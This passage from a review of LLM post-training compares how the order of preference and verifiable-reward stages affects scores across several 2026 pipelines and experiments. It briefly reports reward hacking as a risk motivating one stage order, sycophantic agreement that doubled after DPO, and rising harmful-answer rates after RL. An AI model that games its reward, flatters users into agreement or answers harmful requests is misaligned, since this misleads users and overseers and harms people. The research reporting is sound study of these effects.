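*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer et al., 2026) describes a small reasoning model from Zyphra that uses 0.7 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. After SFT, Zyphra trained it for 1,480 updates of RL, almost entirely on tasks with checkable answers. The tasks were first mathematics and puzzles, then 400 kinds of generated problem whose difficulty tracked the model's ability, and finally mathematics and code. Zyphra then trained the model for 384 updates on chat, style and instruction following. The team wanted to get as much capability as it could from verifiable rewards before adding preference rewards.

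Zyphra's model scored 54.8 on a set of recent LiveCodeBench v6 problems after SFT, 65.0 after the verifiable stages and 64.8 at the end. Zyphra may have sampled the answers differently for the middle score, but the final stage evidently had little effect on coding. In Nemotron-Cascade, by contrast, RLHF came straight after SFT and produced most of the coding gain.

These results are easy to reconcile if whichever RL stage comes first can produce much of the coding gain. Zyphra's verifiable stages also rewarded shorter correct answers, so the model had already learned to be brief before preference training began. This evidence gives some support to the view that RLHF's coding gain in Nemotron-Cascade had little to do with human preferences.

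This pipeline is weaker evidence about the order of the training stages. Creative-writing scores rose from 46.7 after SFT to 63.0 in the finished model, and AIME 2026 scores rose from 68.3 to 89.1. But Washbourne and colleagues report no experiments that isolate the stages, so a version with preference training first might have done better or worse on both.

### Mellum 2 does without a preference stage

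JetBrains, which makes programming tools, went further and trained its 12-billion-parameter coding model with SFT followed by a single RLVR stage, with no RLHF and no KL penalty. In *Mellum 2*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) argue that they did not need a reward model, whose errors might swamp the useful signal, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their RL data. About 22% of the prompts were code, and the rest covered mathematics, tool use, instruction following, logic and general knowledge, so this stage was much broader than most specialised training.

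They trained two versions, one that answers directly (Instruct) and one that reasons first (Thinking):

| | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, RL | Thinking, SFT | Thinking, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 30.9 | 37.2 | 75.1 | 69.9 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 29.9 | 41.7 | 20.0 | 58.4 |
| IFEval | 69.3 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| Win rate against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
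| HarmBench, harmful answers | 8.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 20.6 |

The win rate comes from JetBrains' own pairwise comparisons, so RLVR made the answers slightly more attractive to the judge without any training on preferences. The gains in mathematics and tool use were much larger. But the thinking version lost five points on competitive programming, a task close to the model's main purpose, even though its RL training included code. This kind of forgetting can therefore happen without a preference stage.

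Dropping preference training also left a style problem. In an early run, the Instruct model began to fill its direct answers with "wait" and similar words that signal thinking aloud. Kojic and colleagues reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of these words, and the average number per mathematics answer near the end of training fell from 7.3 to 0.6. They had in effect written one preference into the reward by hand, which works for a fault that a word count can detect but would be much harder for tact or clarity.

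The rise in harmful answers is a more serious problem. Kojic and colleagues attribute it to the known tendency of preference optimisation to loosen refusals, but this pipeline has no preference optimisation. The six categories of RL data did not include safety, so it seems more likely that the model learned to attempt whatever it was asked. The Instruct version also refused fewer harmless requests after RL, which fits this explanation. JetBrains did not train a version with RLHF, so we can't tell whether a preference stage would have kept the model refusing harmful requests.

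### The orders side by side

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training pipeline, starting from Zhipu's open model GLM-4.5-Air, whose stages are ordered largely by the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well. Mathematics and coding come first because their rewards are hardest to exploit, and RLHF comes last. Moving RLHF does not change how many updates it gets, so the argument must be that bad behaviour learned early has more time to become entrenched. A reward model trained on human preferences is an obvious source of such behaviour, since it only estimates what people would like.

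Some developers have abandoned the single sequence of stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following. Each expert starts from the base model and goes through SFT on that field's data, then RL. DeepSeek then combines the experts into one model by on-policy distillation. The mathematics expert never goes through a general preference stage, so the final model can be good at both mathematics and following general preferences without either having been a basis for learning the other. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation follows SFT, and one RL stage then covers reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences.

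In the course slides *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes industry practice as a mixture of sequences, forks and merges. He says the emerging version trains specialists in parallel and ends with distillation. He calls the original cascade "a fun paper" that the field has not accepted as state of the art.

| Model | Order after SFT | Main reason or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025), Wang and colleagues | RLHF → instruction following → mathematics → code → software engineering | Improve reasoning before specialised RL |
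| *GLM-5* (February 2026) | Reasoning and general RL → distillation from earlier stages | Recover lost skills |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (March 2026), Yang and colleagues | Instruction following → multi-domain → distillation → RLHF → long context → code → software engineering | Limit interference between stages |
| ZAYA1-8B (May 2026), Washbourne and colleagues | Mathematics and puzzles → generated problems → mathematics and code → chat, style and instruction following | Build capability from verifiable rewards first |
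| Mellum 2 (May 2026), Kojic and colleagues | One broad RLVR stage | Avoid errors from a reward model |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) | Separate SFT and RL for each field → distillation into one model | Combine specialists |
| *Rufus-Air* (September 2026) | Reasoning → code → instruction following → general, coding and search agents → RLHF | Limit exposure to reward hacking |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* (October 2026) | Distillation → RL on reasoning, agent tasks and preferences | Optimise several rewards in one stage |

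None of the seven pipelines from 2026 starts its main RL sequence with a stage devoted to general preferences. This is good evidence that a capable specialised model does not need one there, but weak evidence that early preference training does harm, because each team changed many things at once. Between its two cascades, NVIDIA changed the base model, the SFT data and the kind of reward model, and cut RLHF from hundreds of updates to about 30. Any of these changes could mask a benefit or harm from the new order.

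The later models also had some indirect preference training before RL began. Nemotron-Cascade 2, for example, learned general conversation during SFT from millions of answers by fully trained assistants, whose developers had probably trained them on preferences. If imitation passes on much of what RLHF teaches, a separate early preference stage adds less.

Developers also make these choices partly out of habit. Rufus-Air's developers say they inherited the decision to put reasoning before instruction following from earlier experiments, though they did check it on their own model. Instruction-following RL produced larger gains when it started from the checkpoint after reasoning RL than from the SFT checkpoint. In terms of the four-version test, that is a positive interaction between two stages. The same check for preference training would compare reasoning RL started from an SFT checkpoint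 with reasoning RL started from a copy of that checkpoint that had been through RLHF.

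## Experiments with and without a preference stage before task training

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has published a comparison with and without the preference stage, which the pipeline records lack. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For the 7B Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, Ai2 also ran RLVR directly from the SFT checkpoint. The paper therefore has scores for the model after SFT alone, SFT and DPO, SFT and RLVR, and all three stages. After RLVR, the version that had DPO scored higher, mainly because it already scored higher before RLVR.

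### The four versions of Olmo 3

Both RLVR runs lasted 1,000 steps, with no KL penalty. The prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, so this stage was broader than most specialisation. It was also not entirely verifiable, because about a fifth of the prompts were chat and another language model graded those answers. Before each run, the team had the starting model attempt every prompt eight times and removed the prompts it usually solved. The two runs therefore used somewhat different prompts, but the SFT model did about equally well with either set.

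In the table, the head start is DPO's effect before RLVR, the final lead is its effect after RLVR, and the interaction is the difference between them.

| | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR | Head start | Interaction | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | +5.1 | −3.3 | +1.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | +5.0 | −1.8 | +3.2 |
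| LiveCodeBench v3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | +7.3 | −4.6 | +2.7 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | +2.7 | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | −0.4 | +4.0 | +3.6 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +2.8 | +4.7 | +7.5 |
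| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | −2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Average** | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | +2.6 | −0.4 | +2.2 |

On average, RLVR added 1.4 points after DPO (74.1 − 72.7) and 1.8 points without it (71.9 − 70.1), an interaction of −0.4 points. The model with DPO led by 2.6 points before RLVR and by 2.2 points afterwards.

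Ettinger and colleagues write that RL brings "greater improvements" after DPO than directly after SFT. In their results, RL after DPO reached a higher final score, but the improvement was slightly smaller. A developer running only one of the two stages would have done better with DPO, which scored 72.7 alone, against 71.9 for RLVR alone.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

A reasoning model's answers vary each time it is run on the same test. To measure how much this affects scores, Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, 0.9 on IFEval, 0.5 on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on LiveCodeBench. They give no figure for AIME 2025, but it is the same kind of test as AIME 2024, so its scores probably vary about as much.

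If the errors on different tests are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points for the final lead in the ten-test average and about 0.4 points for the interaction. The lead of 2.2 points is far too large to be evaluation noise, but the interaction of −0.4 points could easily be noise.

That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. On LiveCodeBench, DPO's lead shrank from 7.3 points to 2.7, and both the lead and the decrease are well beyond the noise. On AIME 2025, the lead shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8, a decrease of a little over twice the standard deviation of the difference between two scores. On IFEval, DPO lowered the model's score by 2 points, RLVR more than made up for it, and the two versions' final scores were too close to distinguish.

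Across the four mathematics and coding tests, RLVR raised the SFT model's score by about 2 points and lowered the DPO model's by 0.8, cutting the DPO model's lead from about 5 points to 2.4. The interaction between DPO and RLVR was therefore clearly negative in the fields where specialisation usually takes place, and the best model in this comparison had DPO and no RLVR.

GPQA and BigBench-Hard shift the average in the opposite direction. RLVR lowered the SFT model's GPQA score by 3.1 points and raised the DPO model's by 1.6, which looks like protection against forgetting, but GPQA is the noisiest of the ten tests. The finished 7B Think model, which also had DPO followed by RLVR, averaged 46.2 on GPQA over three runs, four points below the 50.2 in this comparison. Without GPQA, the final lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.6 and the interaction goes from −0.4 to about −0.9.

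Scores taken during training show a similar pattern. The SFT and DPO models ended at about the same level on Omega, a mathematics test whose training problems were among the RLVR prompts. The DPO model kept its advantage throughout on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. DPO's benefit was therefore most likely to disappear where RLVR had trained the model on the kind of problem being tested.

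The noise figures cover only repeated tests of a finished model. A second training run could also have produced different scores, and Ai2 reports one run for each version, so the size of the lead is less certain than the calculation suggests.

### How the preference pairs were made

For each of 200,000 prompts in this DPO stage, the team took an answer from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and an answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, as the rejected one. The team assumed that the larger model would usually do better, and no person compared the answers.

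This method is called delta learning. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes. They tested this by counting bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, and had gone far beyond the numbers in the examples.

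The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training the model to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. In a larger trial, training on pairs of answers from a 3-billion- and a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the results of training on the *Tülu 3* preference data, which relied on much stronger models and used GPT-4o as a judge.

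Olmo 3 used the method with a stronger source of answers. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the ten tests, against 70.3 for a development version of the Olmo SFT model. But more SFT on Qwen's answers lowered the Olmo model's average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This shows that the head start came from the contrast between good and bad answers, not simply from seeing more good ones.

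The training was general in that its prompts included everyday conversation, instruction following, science, safety and many languages. It was also preference training in the technical sense, since DPO learned from better and worse answers. But the pairs reflected a difference in ability between two models rather than preferences people had expressed. About a fifth of the prompts were mathematics or code, whereas Wang and colleagues removed such prompts from RLHF. Some of Olmo's head start in mathematics and coding may therefore come from early practice in those subjects.

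Ai2's work on its Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, gives an idea of what more conventional preferences would have done. Starting from an SFT model that averaged 51.9 on a set of nine tests, the team compared pairs based on model size with pairs chosen by a GPT-4.1 judge:

| | Average | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.9 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| DPO on pairs chosen by the judge | 57.4 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
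| DPO on pairs based on model size | 57.6 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| DPO on both | 60.4 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

The two kinds of pair gave nearly the same average, but the judge's choices brought only about half the gain in mathematics. The judge's pairs had reached just 55.4 when most of the competing answers came from strong models, and they improved once the team added weak models and always rejected the worst answer. A preference stage closer to human taste would probably give a model specialising in mathematics a smaller head start than Olmo's did. All these scores were measured before RLVR, so it is unclear how long each gain would last.

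DPO on such pairs can also cause lasting sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Pairs based on model size raised the rate more than the judge's pairs did.

### Whether the gain lasts through longer training

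The 32B Think model went through the same stages, and Ai2 released it twice. Think 3.0 had 750 steps of RLVR. For Think 3.1, Ai2 continued the same run to 2,300 steps, with further passes over the same prompts. Comparing the two releases therefore shows the effect of longer task training.

| | SFT | DPO | Think 3.0 | Think 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
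| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points. Almost half of that gain was lost after 750 steps of RLVR, and all of it after 2,300, while mathematics and instruction following kept improving. The loss is far larger than the noise on this test, even though the RLVR prompts included chat, with rewards from a judge model. The gain on PopQA disappeared within the first 750 steps.

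Olmo's 32B Think model kept less of its gain from preference training than Nemotron-Cascade's models, which kept at least three quarters of their RLHF gain on a similar test. Olmo's other models also did better. The 7B Think model's AlpacaEval score rose from 50.6 after DPO to 52.1 after RLVR. Among the Instruct models, the 7B kept 19.1 of the 21.5 points that DPO had added, and the 32B kept 17.6 of 27.5.

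DPO may still have been helping when the score returned to its old level, because RLVR might have pushed an SFT model without DPO below 69.1. Ettinger and colleagues ran the four-version comparison only at 7B, so the 32B scores show forgetting but not the size of any remaining lead. They do make the 7B result look less permanent, because it was measured after 1,000 steps and the 32B model lost more than half of its AlpacaEval gain after step 750.

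### A lower-scoring start that learned better

Olmo's Instruct models provide the best evidence in these experiments that preference training can improve later learning as well as the starting score. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so preference pairs that favour the larger model's answer also teach a model to be wordy. To counter this, the team kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

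The model trained on filtered preference pairs gave shorter answers and did worse on length-sensitive tests such as AIME and MATH. After RLVR, however, it overtook the model trained on unfiltered pairs. Its scores rose more steadily during RLVR, while the other model tended to become unstable or get worse sooner. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a model that gives shorter answers makes better use of the 8K-token answer limit during RLVR at the 7B scale.

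Both versions had preference training, so this result concerns how to do the stage rather than whether to do it. It is consistent with the suspicion that shorter answers produced much of the benefit of RLHF in Nemotron-Cascade. It also means that the DPO checkpoint with the best scores may be the wrong one for RL, as Kang and colleagues found for SFT.

### The earlier comparison in Tülu 3

Ai2 had tried something similar a year earlier. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, separately from a DPO checkpoint and the SFT checkpoint it was trained from. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the reward an answer will earn, and kept a KL penalty.

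Both starting points reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from where it began, as measured by KL divergence. The stronger starting model usually did better on test problems. The results are shown as curves rather than a table of final scores, so an exact interaction can't be calculated from them. As in the Olmo results, the later training closed the gap on the problems it targeted and left some advantage elsewhere.

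The extra distance matters because, in the same experiments, models that moved further from their starting point usually ended with lower averages across all tests. A preference stage that reduces how much RLVR has to change the model might therefore reduce forgetting, although Lambert and colleagues did not test that directly.

In the final *Tülu 3* models, RLVR did not erase the preference gains. The 8B model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 34.5, while the 70B model's AlpacaEval score went from 49.6 to 49.8. Three differences from Olmo 3's 32B Think could each explain why these models kept more of their preference gains. They were trained with a KL penalty, they improved only modestly during RLVR, and the team picked checkpoints from before the end of training. RLVR hardly changed the 70B model, so there was little chance of losing those gains.

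### What might change with RLHF in place of DPO

No published study appears to have repeated the Olmo comparison with RLHF. The DPO results may not predict what RLHF would do, because DPO only trains a model to favour one fixed answer over another. Both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline with two DPO stages meant to give RL a broadly capable starting model. It adds an imitation term to keep the preferred answer likely. The term is strong for factual answers and weak or absent for matters of style.

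In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF before any RLVR, using the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same preferences. RLHF with PPO reached slightly lower average scores and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The researchers had not tuned the reward model, so RLHF might have done better with more work. These results suggest that models trained with either method would start RLVR with similar average scores, but the comparison ended before RLVR, so it does not show whether the two methods prepare a model for it equally well.

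On-policy distillation, like RLHF, trains a model on its own answers, and two studies of it suggest how much that could matter. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares RLVR from distilled checkpoints with RLVR from SFT checkpoints that were slightly more accurate on average. The SFT models stopped improving by step 100, while the distilled models were still improving at step 260. Distillation thus had a positive interaction with RLVR without giving the models a head start in accuracy, the opposite of what Olmo's DPO stage produced.

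*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on geometry problems. Before RL, the distilled model was more likely than two SFT models to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. After RL with GRPO, the distilled model solved 73.4% of the problems within 16 attempts, while the SFT models solved 72.4% and 73.5%, and there was no detectable difference between them. Training on a model's own answers can thus improve its later learning in one setting and have no measurable lasting effect in another, so it is risky to assume that RLHF would give a more lasting benefit than DPO did.

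## Experiments that reverse the order of the stages

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison similar to the Olmo one, using RLHF instead of DPO. They trained models on general conversation (the preference stage) and mathematics in both orders, and compared them with models trained on only one of the two. With Qwen, putting the preference stage first produced the better all-round model. With Llama, the same order made the model lose nearly everything it had learned in the preference stage.

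### Chat and mathematics in both orders

The main experiment started from the base model Qwen-2.5-7B, with no SFT. In the chat stage, the model answered about 7,500 requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, and a reward model scored the answers. This is general preference training by RLHF, except that the model reasoned before answering. Cai and colleagues took this recipe from *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). In the mathematics stage, the model worked on about 8,500 problems and received a reward for each correct answer in the right format.

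The mathematics score below averages MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME 2024. The chat score averages AlpacaEval, WildBench and a creative-writing test. WildBench compares answers to real requests with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100. An epoch is one pass over a stage's data.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, 2 epochs | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Mathematics only, 4 epochs | 60.3 | 8.1 |
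| Chat only, 2 epochs | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat only, 4 epochs | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics 2, then chat 2 | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics 4, then chat 2 | 60.9 | 39.3 |
| Chat 2, then mathematics 2 | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Chat 4, then mathematics 2 | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| Chat 4, then mathematics 4 | 60.0 | 40.3 |

Cai and colleagues look for forgetting in the field the model learned first and rigidity in the second. They measure rigidity as how far the model falls short of one trained on the second field alone.

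With two epochs of each, chat skill fell by 6.9 points when mathematics followed it, while mathematics fell by only 1.3 when chat followed. Rigidity went the other way. The model that learned mathematics first ended 9.6 points below the chat-only model on chat. The model that learned chat first ended just 0.9 points below the mathematics-only model on mathematics. (The paper's text puts this last gap at 1.3, but its full results give 61.3 and 60.4.)

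In these results, preference training looks like the better foundation for later learning, but its own gains are more easily lost in later training. The chat-first Qwen model forgot some of its chat skill but still finished ahead on chat, 41.0 to 38.3, because the mathematics-first model never learned as much.

There is very little evidence that chat training made the model at all rigid in mathematics. The chat-first model scored slightly higher than the mathematics-only model on MATH-500 (78.2 against 77.2) and GSM8K (92.2 against 91.8). Its overall deficit comes entirely from AIME, where it gave five fewer correct answers in 120 attempts (four at each of 30 problems). The chat-first model also had twice as much training in total as the mathematics-only model. Compared with a model trained on mathematics for all four epochs, it was level in mathematics and 33 points ahead on chat.

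The contrast between the two kinds of damage also depends on the scales of the chat and mathematics scores. The two specialists differ by 44.6 points on chat but by only 6.5 on mathematics, so a one-point loss is a much larger share of the gap in mathematics. As shares of these gaps, the losses from training on chat first were 15% through forgetting and 14% through rigidity, while those from training on mathematics first were 20% and 22%. The mathematics shares again depend on a few AIME answers, but they give no reason to think that Qwen forgot chat more readily than mathematics.

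The length of each stage seems to matter as much as the order. Four epochs of chat followed by two of mathematics gave the best mathematics score in the table and kept most of the chat gain. Doubling the mathematics stage lowered both scores, with chat falling by 6.9 points. Ai2 saw the same pattern in Olmo's 32B model, whose preference gains shrank as RLVR went on. However, each row is a single training run, so small differences between rows could easily be chance.

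### A different result on Llama

Cai and colleagues repeated both orders with Llama-3.1-8B, using easier mathematics problems:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 |

The Llama model lost its preference gains when it was trained on chat first and mathematics second. Its WildBench score fell from 35.6 after chat training to −35.0 after mathematics training. In the reverse order, training on mathematics first did not make chat harder to learn, and the model finished slightly above the chat-only model. The chat-first model scored 3.9 points higher on mathematics than the mathematics-first model, but without a Llama model trained only on mathematics, we can't tell whether the preference stage helped it learn.

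One likely reason is that mathematics training had to change Llama far more. Qwen already scored 54.8 in mathematics after the chat stage and needed only a few more points, whereas Llama had to rise from 5.0 to 36.0. In *Tülu 3*, the models that RLVR changed most also usually ended with lower average scores. If this explanation is right, preference gains should survive best in a model that is already fairly good at its speciality, as the Nemotron-Cascade models were after their heavy SFT.

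Bhaskar and colleagues provide some separate evidence that chat training adds less after a model has specialised in mathematics. Their chat recipe raised the average score of OpenThinker2-7B, a strong mathematics model built on Qwen, from 37.4 to 40.5 on four chat and writing tests. The same recipe raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was first given a short round of SFT, from 33.6 to 48.3. The mathematics model finished nearly eight points behind despite starting ahead, but the two models' earlier training differed in many ways besides mathematics.

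### Adding a third stage

Cai and colleagues also added a stage of instruction-following RL to the end of both Qwen sequences:

| Order | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat → mathematics → instructions | 59.9 | 31.5 | 39.2 |
| Mathematics → chat → instructions | 0.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 |

Starting with chat gave much better results on all three. But the new stage lowered that model's chat score by 9.5 points, while its mathematics performance barely changed. Instruction-following RL also lowered preference scores in Nemotron-Cascade.

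The collapse to 0.9 in the other order looks more like a formatting failure than a loss of mathematical ability. A model that could no longer solve even the easy problems in GSM8K would probably have got worse elsewhere too, but this one averaged 35.3 on tests of general knowledge and logic, compared with 30.4 for the model trained in the opposite order.

An earlier trial suggests the same thing. When Cai and colleagues rewarded mathematics answers only for being correct, mathematics scores dropped sharply during the next stage, chat training. When they also required the reasoning and the answer to appear inside the right tags in the right order, scores kept improving through the chat stage. So in some of the cases these experiments count as forgetting, the model may still find the answer but no longer present it in a format the test can read.

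### Two readings of the same entropy changes

Cai and colleagues explain their results through the model's entropy. They measured it on each batch of training prompts and found that it usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model that had learned mathematics first had lower entropy throughout chat training than one trained on chat from the start. A model that had learned chat first began mathematics with higher entropy, which they think helped it explore. They therefore recommend starting with the stages that preserve entropy.

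This is the opposite of the usual worry that preference training makes a model's outputs too uniform for it to benefit from later RL. But entropy was only plotted alongside the scores, not varied independently, so the experiment doesn't show that entropy caused the difference.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, saw entropy move in the same directions but gave nearly the opposite advice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on code, mathematics, general knowledge questions and creative writing. Programs checked the answers in the first three fields. For writing, a judge model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

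To choose an order, they trained a separate copy of the model on each field and measured how the other fields changed:

transfer from field A to field B = log(score on B after training on A) − log(score on B before)

Training on general questions lowered the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, a transfer of −0.16. Training on writing moved the general-question score from 41.5 to 42.0, a transfer of +0.01. On these figures, writing should come after general questions, because the reverse order would lower the writing score. Li and colleagues calculated the transfer for every pair of fields and added up the effects for each possible order. The method assumes that transfer stays the same whatever the model has learned in between, and that training on a field always brings the model to the same score in that field. The best predicted order was code, then mathematics, then general questions, then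 writing, and the worst was the reverse.

| Field | Before RL | RL on that field alone | Predicted best order | All fields mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.5 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 54.8 |
| General questions | 41.5 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| Code | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| Creative writing | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

Writing improved more when it was trained after three stages of checkable tasks than when it was trained alone, the opposite of the rigidity that Cai and colleagues found on Qwen. Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier stages helped by lowering entropy. To test this, they trained the original model on writing alone at a sampling temperature of 0.1 instead of 1.0, and its score rose from 78.3 to 82.5. When they trained on general questions at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0, the score fell from 51.4 to 13.9. They take this as a sign that the higher entropy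 left by a writing stage would hurt a later structured one.

The second test is weak evidence about order. Sampling at a higher temperature isn't the same as having learned a more varied style, and the fall to 13.9 suggests the training broke down. NVIDIA got good results at similar temperatures in Nemotron-Cascade.

The two studies probably differ mainly because they started from different kinds of model. Cai and colleagues began with base models, so their chat stage was the models' first general preference training. Li and colleagues began with an instruct model, which had already learned from broad preferences before any of the four stages. Their recommended order is therefore general preference training, then structured tasks, then a narrow preference stage for writing. Their result is evidence against starting the specialised stages with creative writing, but it has little bearing on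 whether broad preference training should come before all of them.

The preference stages also differed in breadth. The chat prompts included code as well as writing, so training on them might also help with mathematics. Training on creative writing changed the scores in the other three fields by only half a point each.

Both studies found that later training on checkable tasks can make a model forget some of what it learned from preferences. In *Omni-Thinker*, however, the damage came from training on general questions and, to a lesser extent, code, while training on mathematics alone left the writing score unchanged.

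### DPO before or after GRPO

A preference stage can also make a later stage less effective by leaving the model too sure of its answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues found signs of this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), a study of political and social opinions. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice survey questions, with answers typical of a particular group, such as Democrats or Republicans. All the models had SFT first, then either DPO followed by GRPO or the reverse.

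In the main experiment, the last stage used a lopsided set of answers and every earlier stage used a balanced one. The researchers measured how far each model exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the training answers were the Democrats' and the finished model sided with them 90% of the time, the exaggeration would be 20 points. Averaged over the three models and three ways of dividing the respondents (party, education and religion), the results on questions covered in training were:

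| Stages | Exaggeration (points) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT → DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT → GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT → GRPO → DPO | 12.9 |
| SFT → DPO → GRPO | 4.4 |

Ending with DPO gave the larger exaggeration in eight of the nine combinations of model and division. But comparing the two longest sequences doesn't isolate the effect of order, because each used a different method to train on the lopsided data.

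The two sequences that end in GRPO allow a cleaner comparison, in which adding a balanced DPO stage beforehand halved the average exaggeration. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the models so confident that all eight sampled answers to a question were often the same, leaving GRPO with little to learn from. Confidence was indeed highest after DPO and then GRPO. However, while exaggeration fell sharply in the Llama and Olmo models, it rose in all three Qwen comparisons.

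The researchers also tested whether a final stage could undo an existing political leaning. They started from 11 SFT versions of each model, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and varied the mix of answers in the last stage. With DPO and then GRPO, no mix restored an even balance in 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen and 8 of the Olmo. With GRPO and then DPO, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. Using both methods after SFT generally made a leaning harder to remove than using either one alone, but which order made it harder depended on the model.

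A second round of SFT using a nearly balanced set of answers removed every leaning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SFT used a learning rate forty times higher than DPO and GRPO, so its updates could change the model far more.

The models answered these questions with a single option number, which is very different from solving problems or writing software. When they reasoned before answering, the exaggeration largely disappeared. The study is most useful as a warning against treating all preference training alike. Chat RL raised entropy in Cai and colleagues' experiments, while DPO made these models more certain of their answers, so the two could prepare a model quite differently for later RL.

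### Training on both at once

Developers can avoid choosing an order by putting both kinds of data into every batch. Cai and colleagues tried this with equal amounts of chat and mathematics and the same total number of updates as the two-stage runs. The Qwen model trained on this equal mixture scored 58.9 on mathematics and 38.0 on chat, below the chat-first model on both. Even a mixture with 90% mathematics scored lower on mathematics than the mathematics-only model.

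They trace this to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would most improve its reward on some data. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 2) for mathematics and (1, −1) for chat. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1 − 2 = −1. A negative total means a small step along either gradient makes the other task worse.

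An older technique called gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them together:

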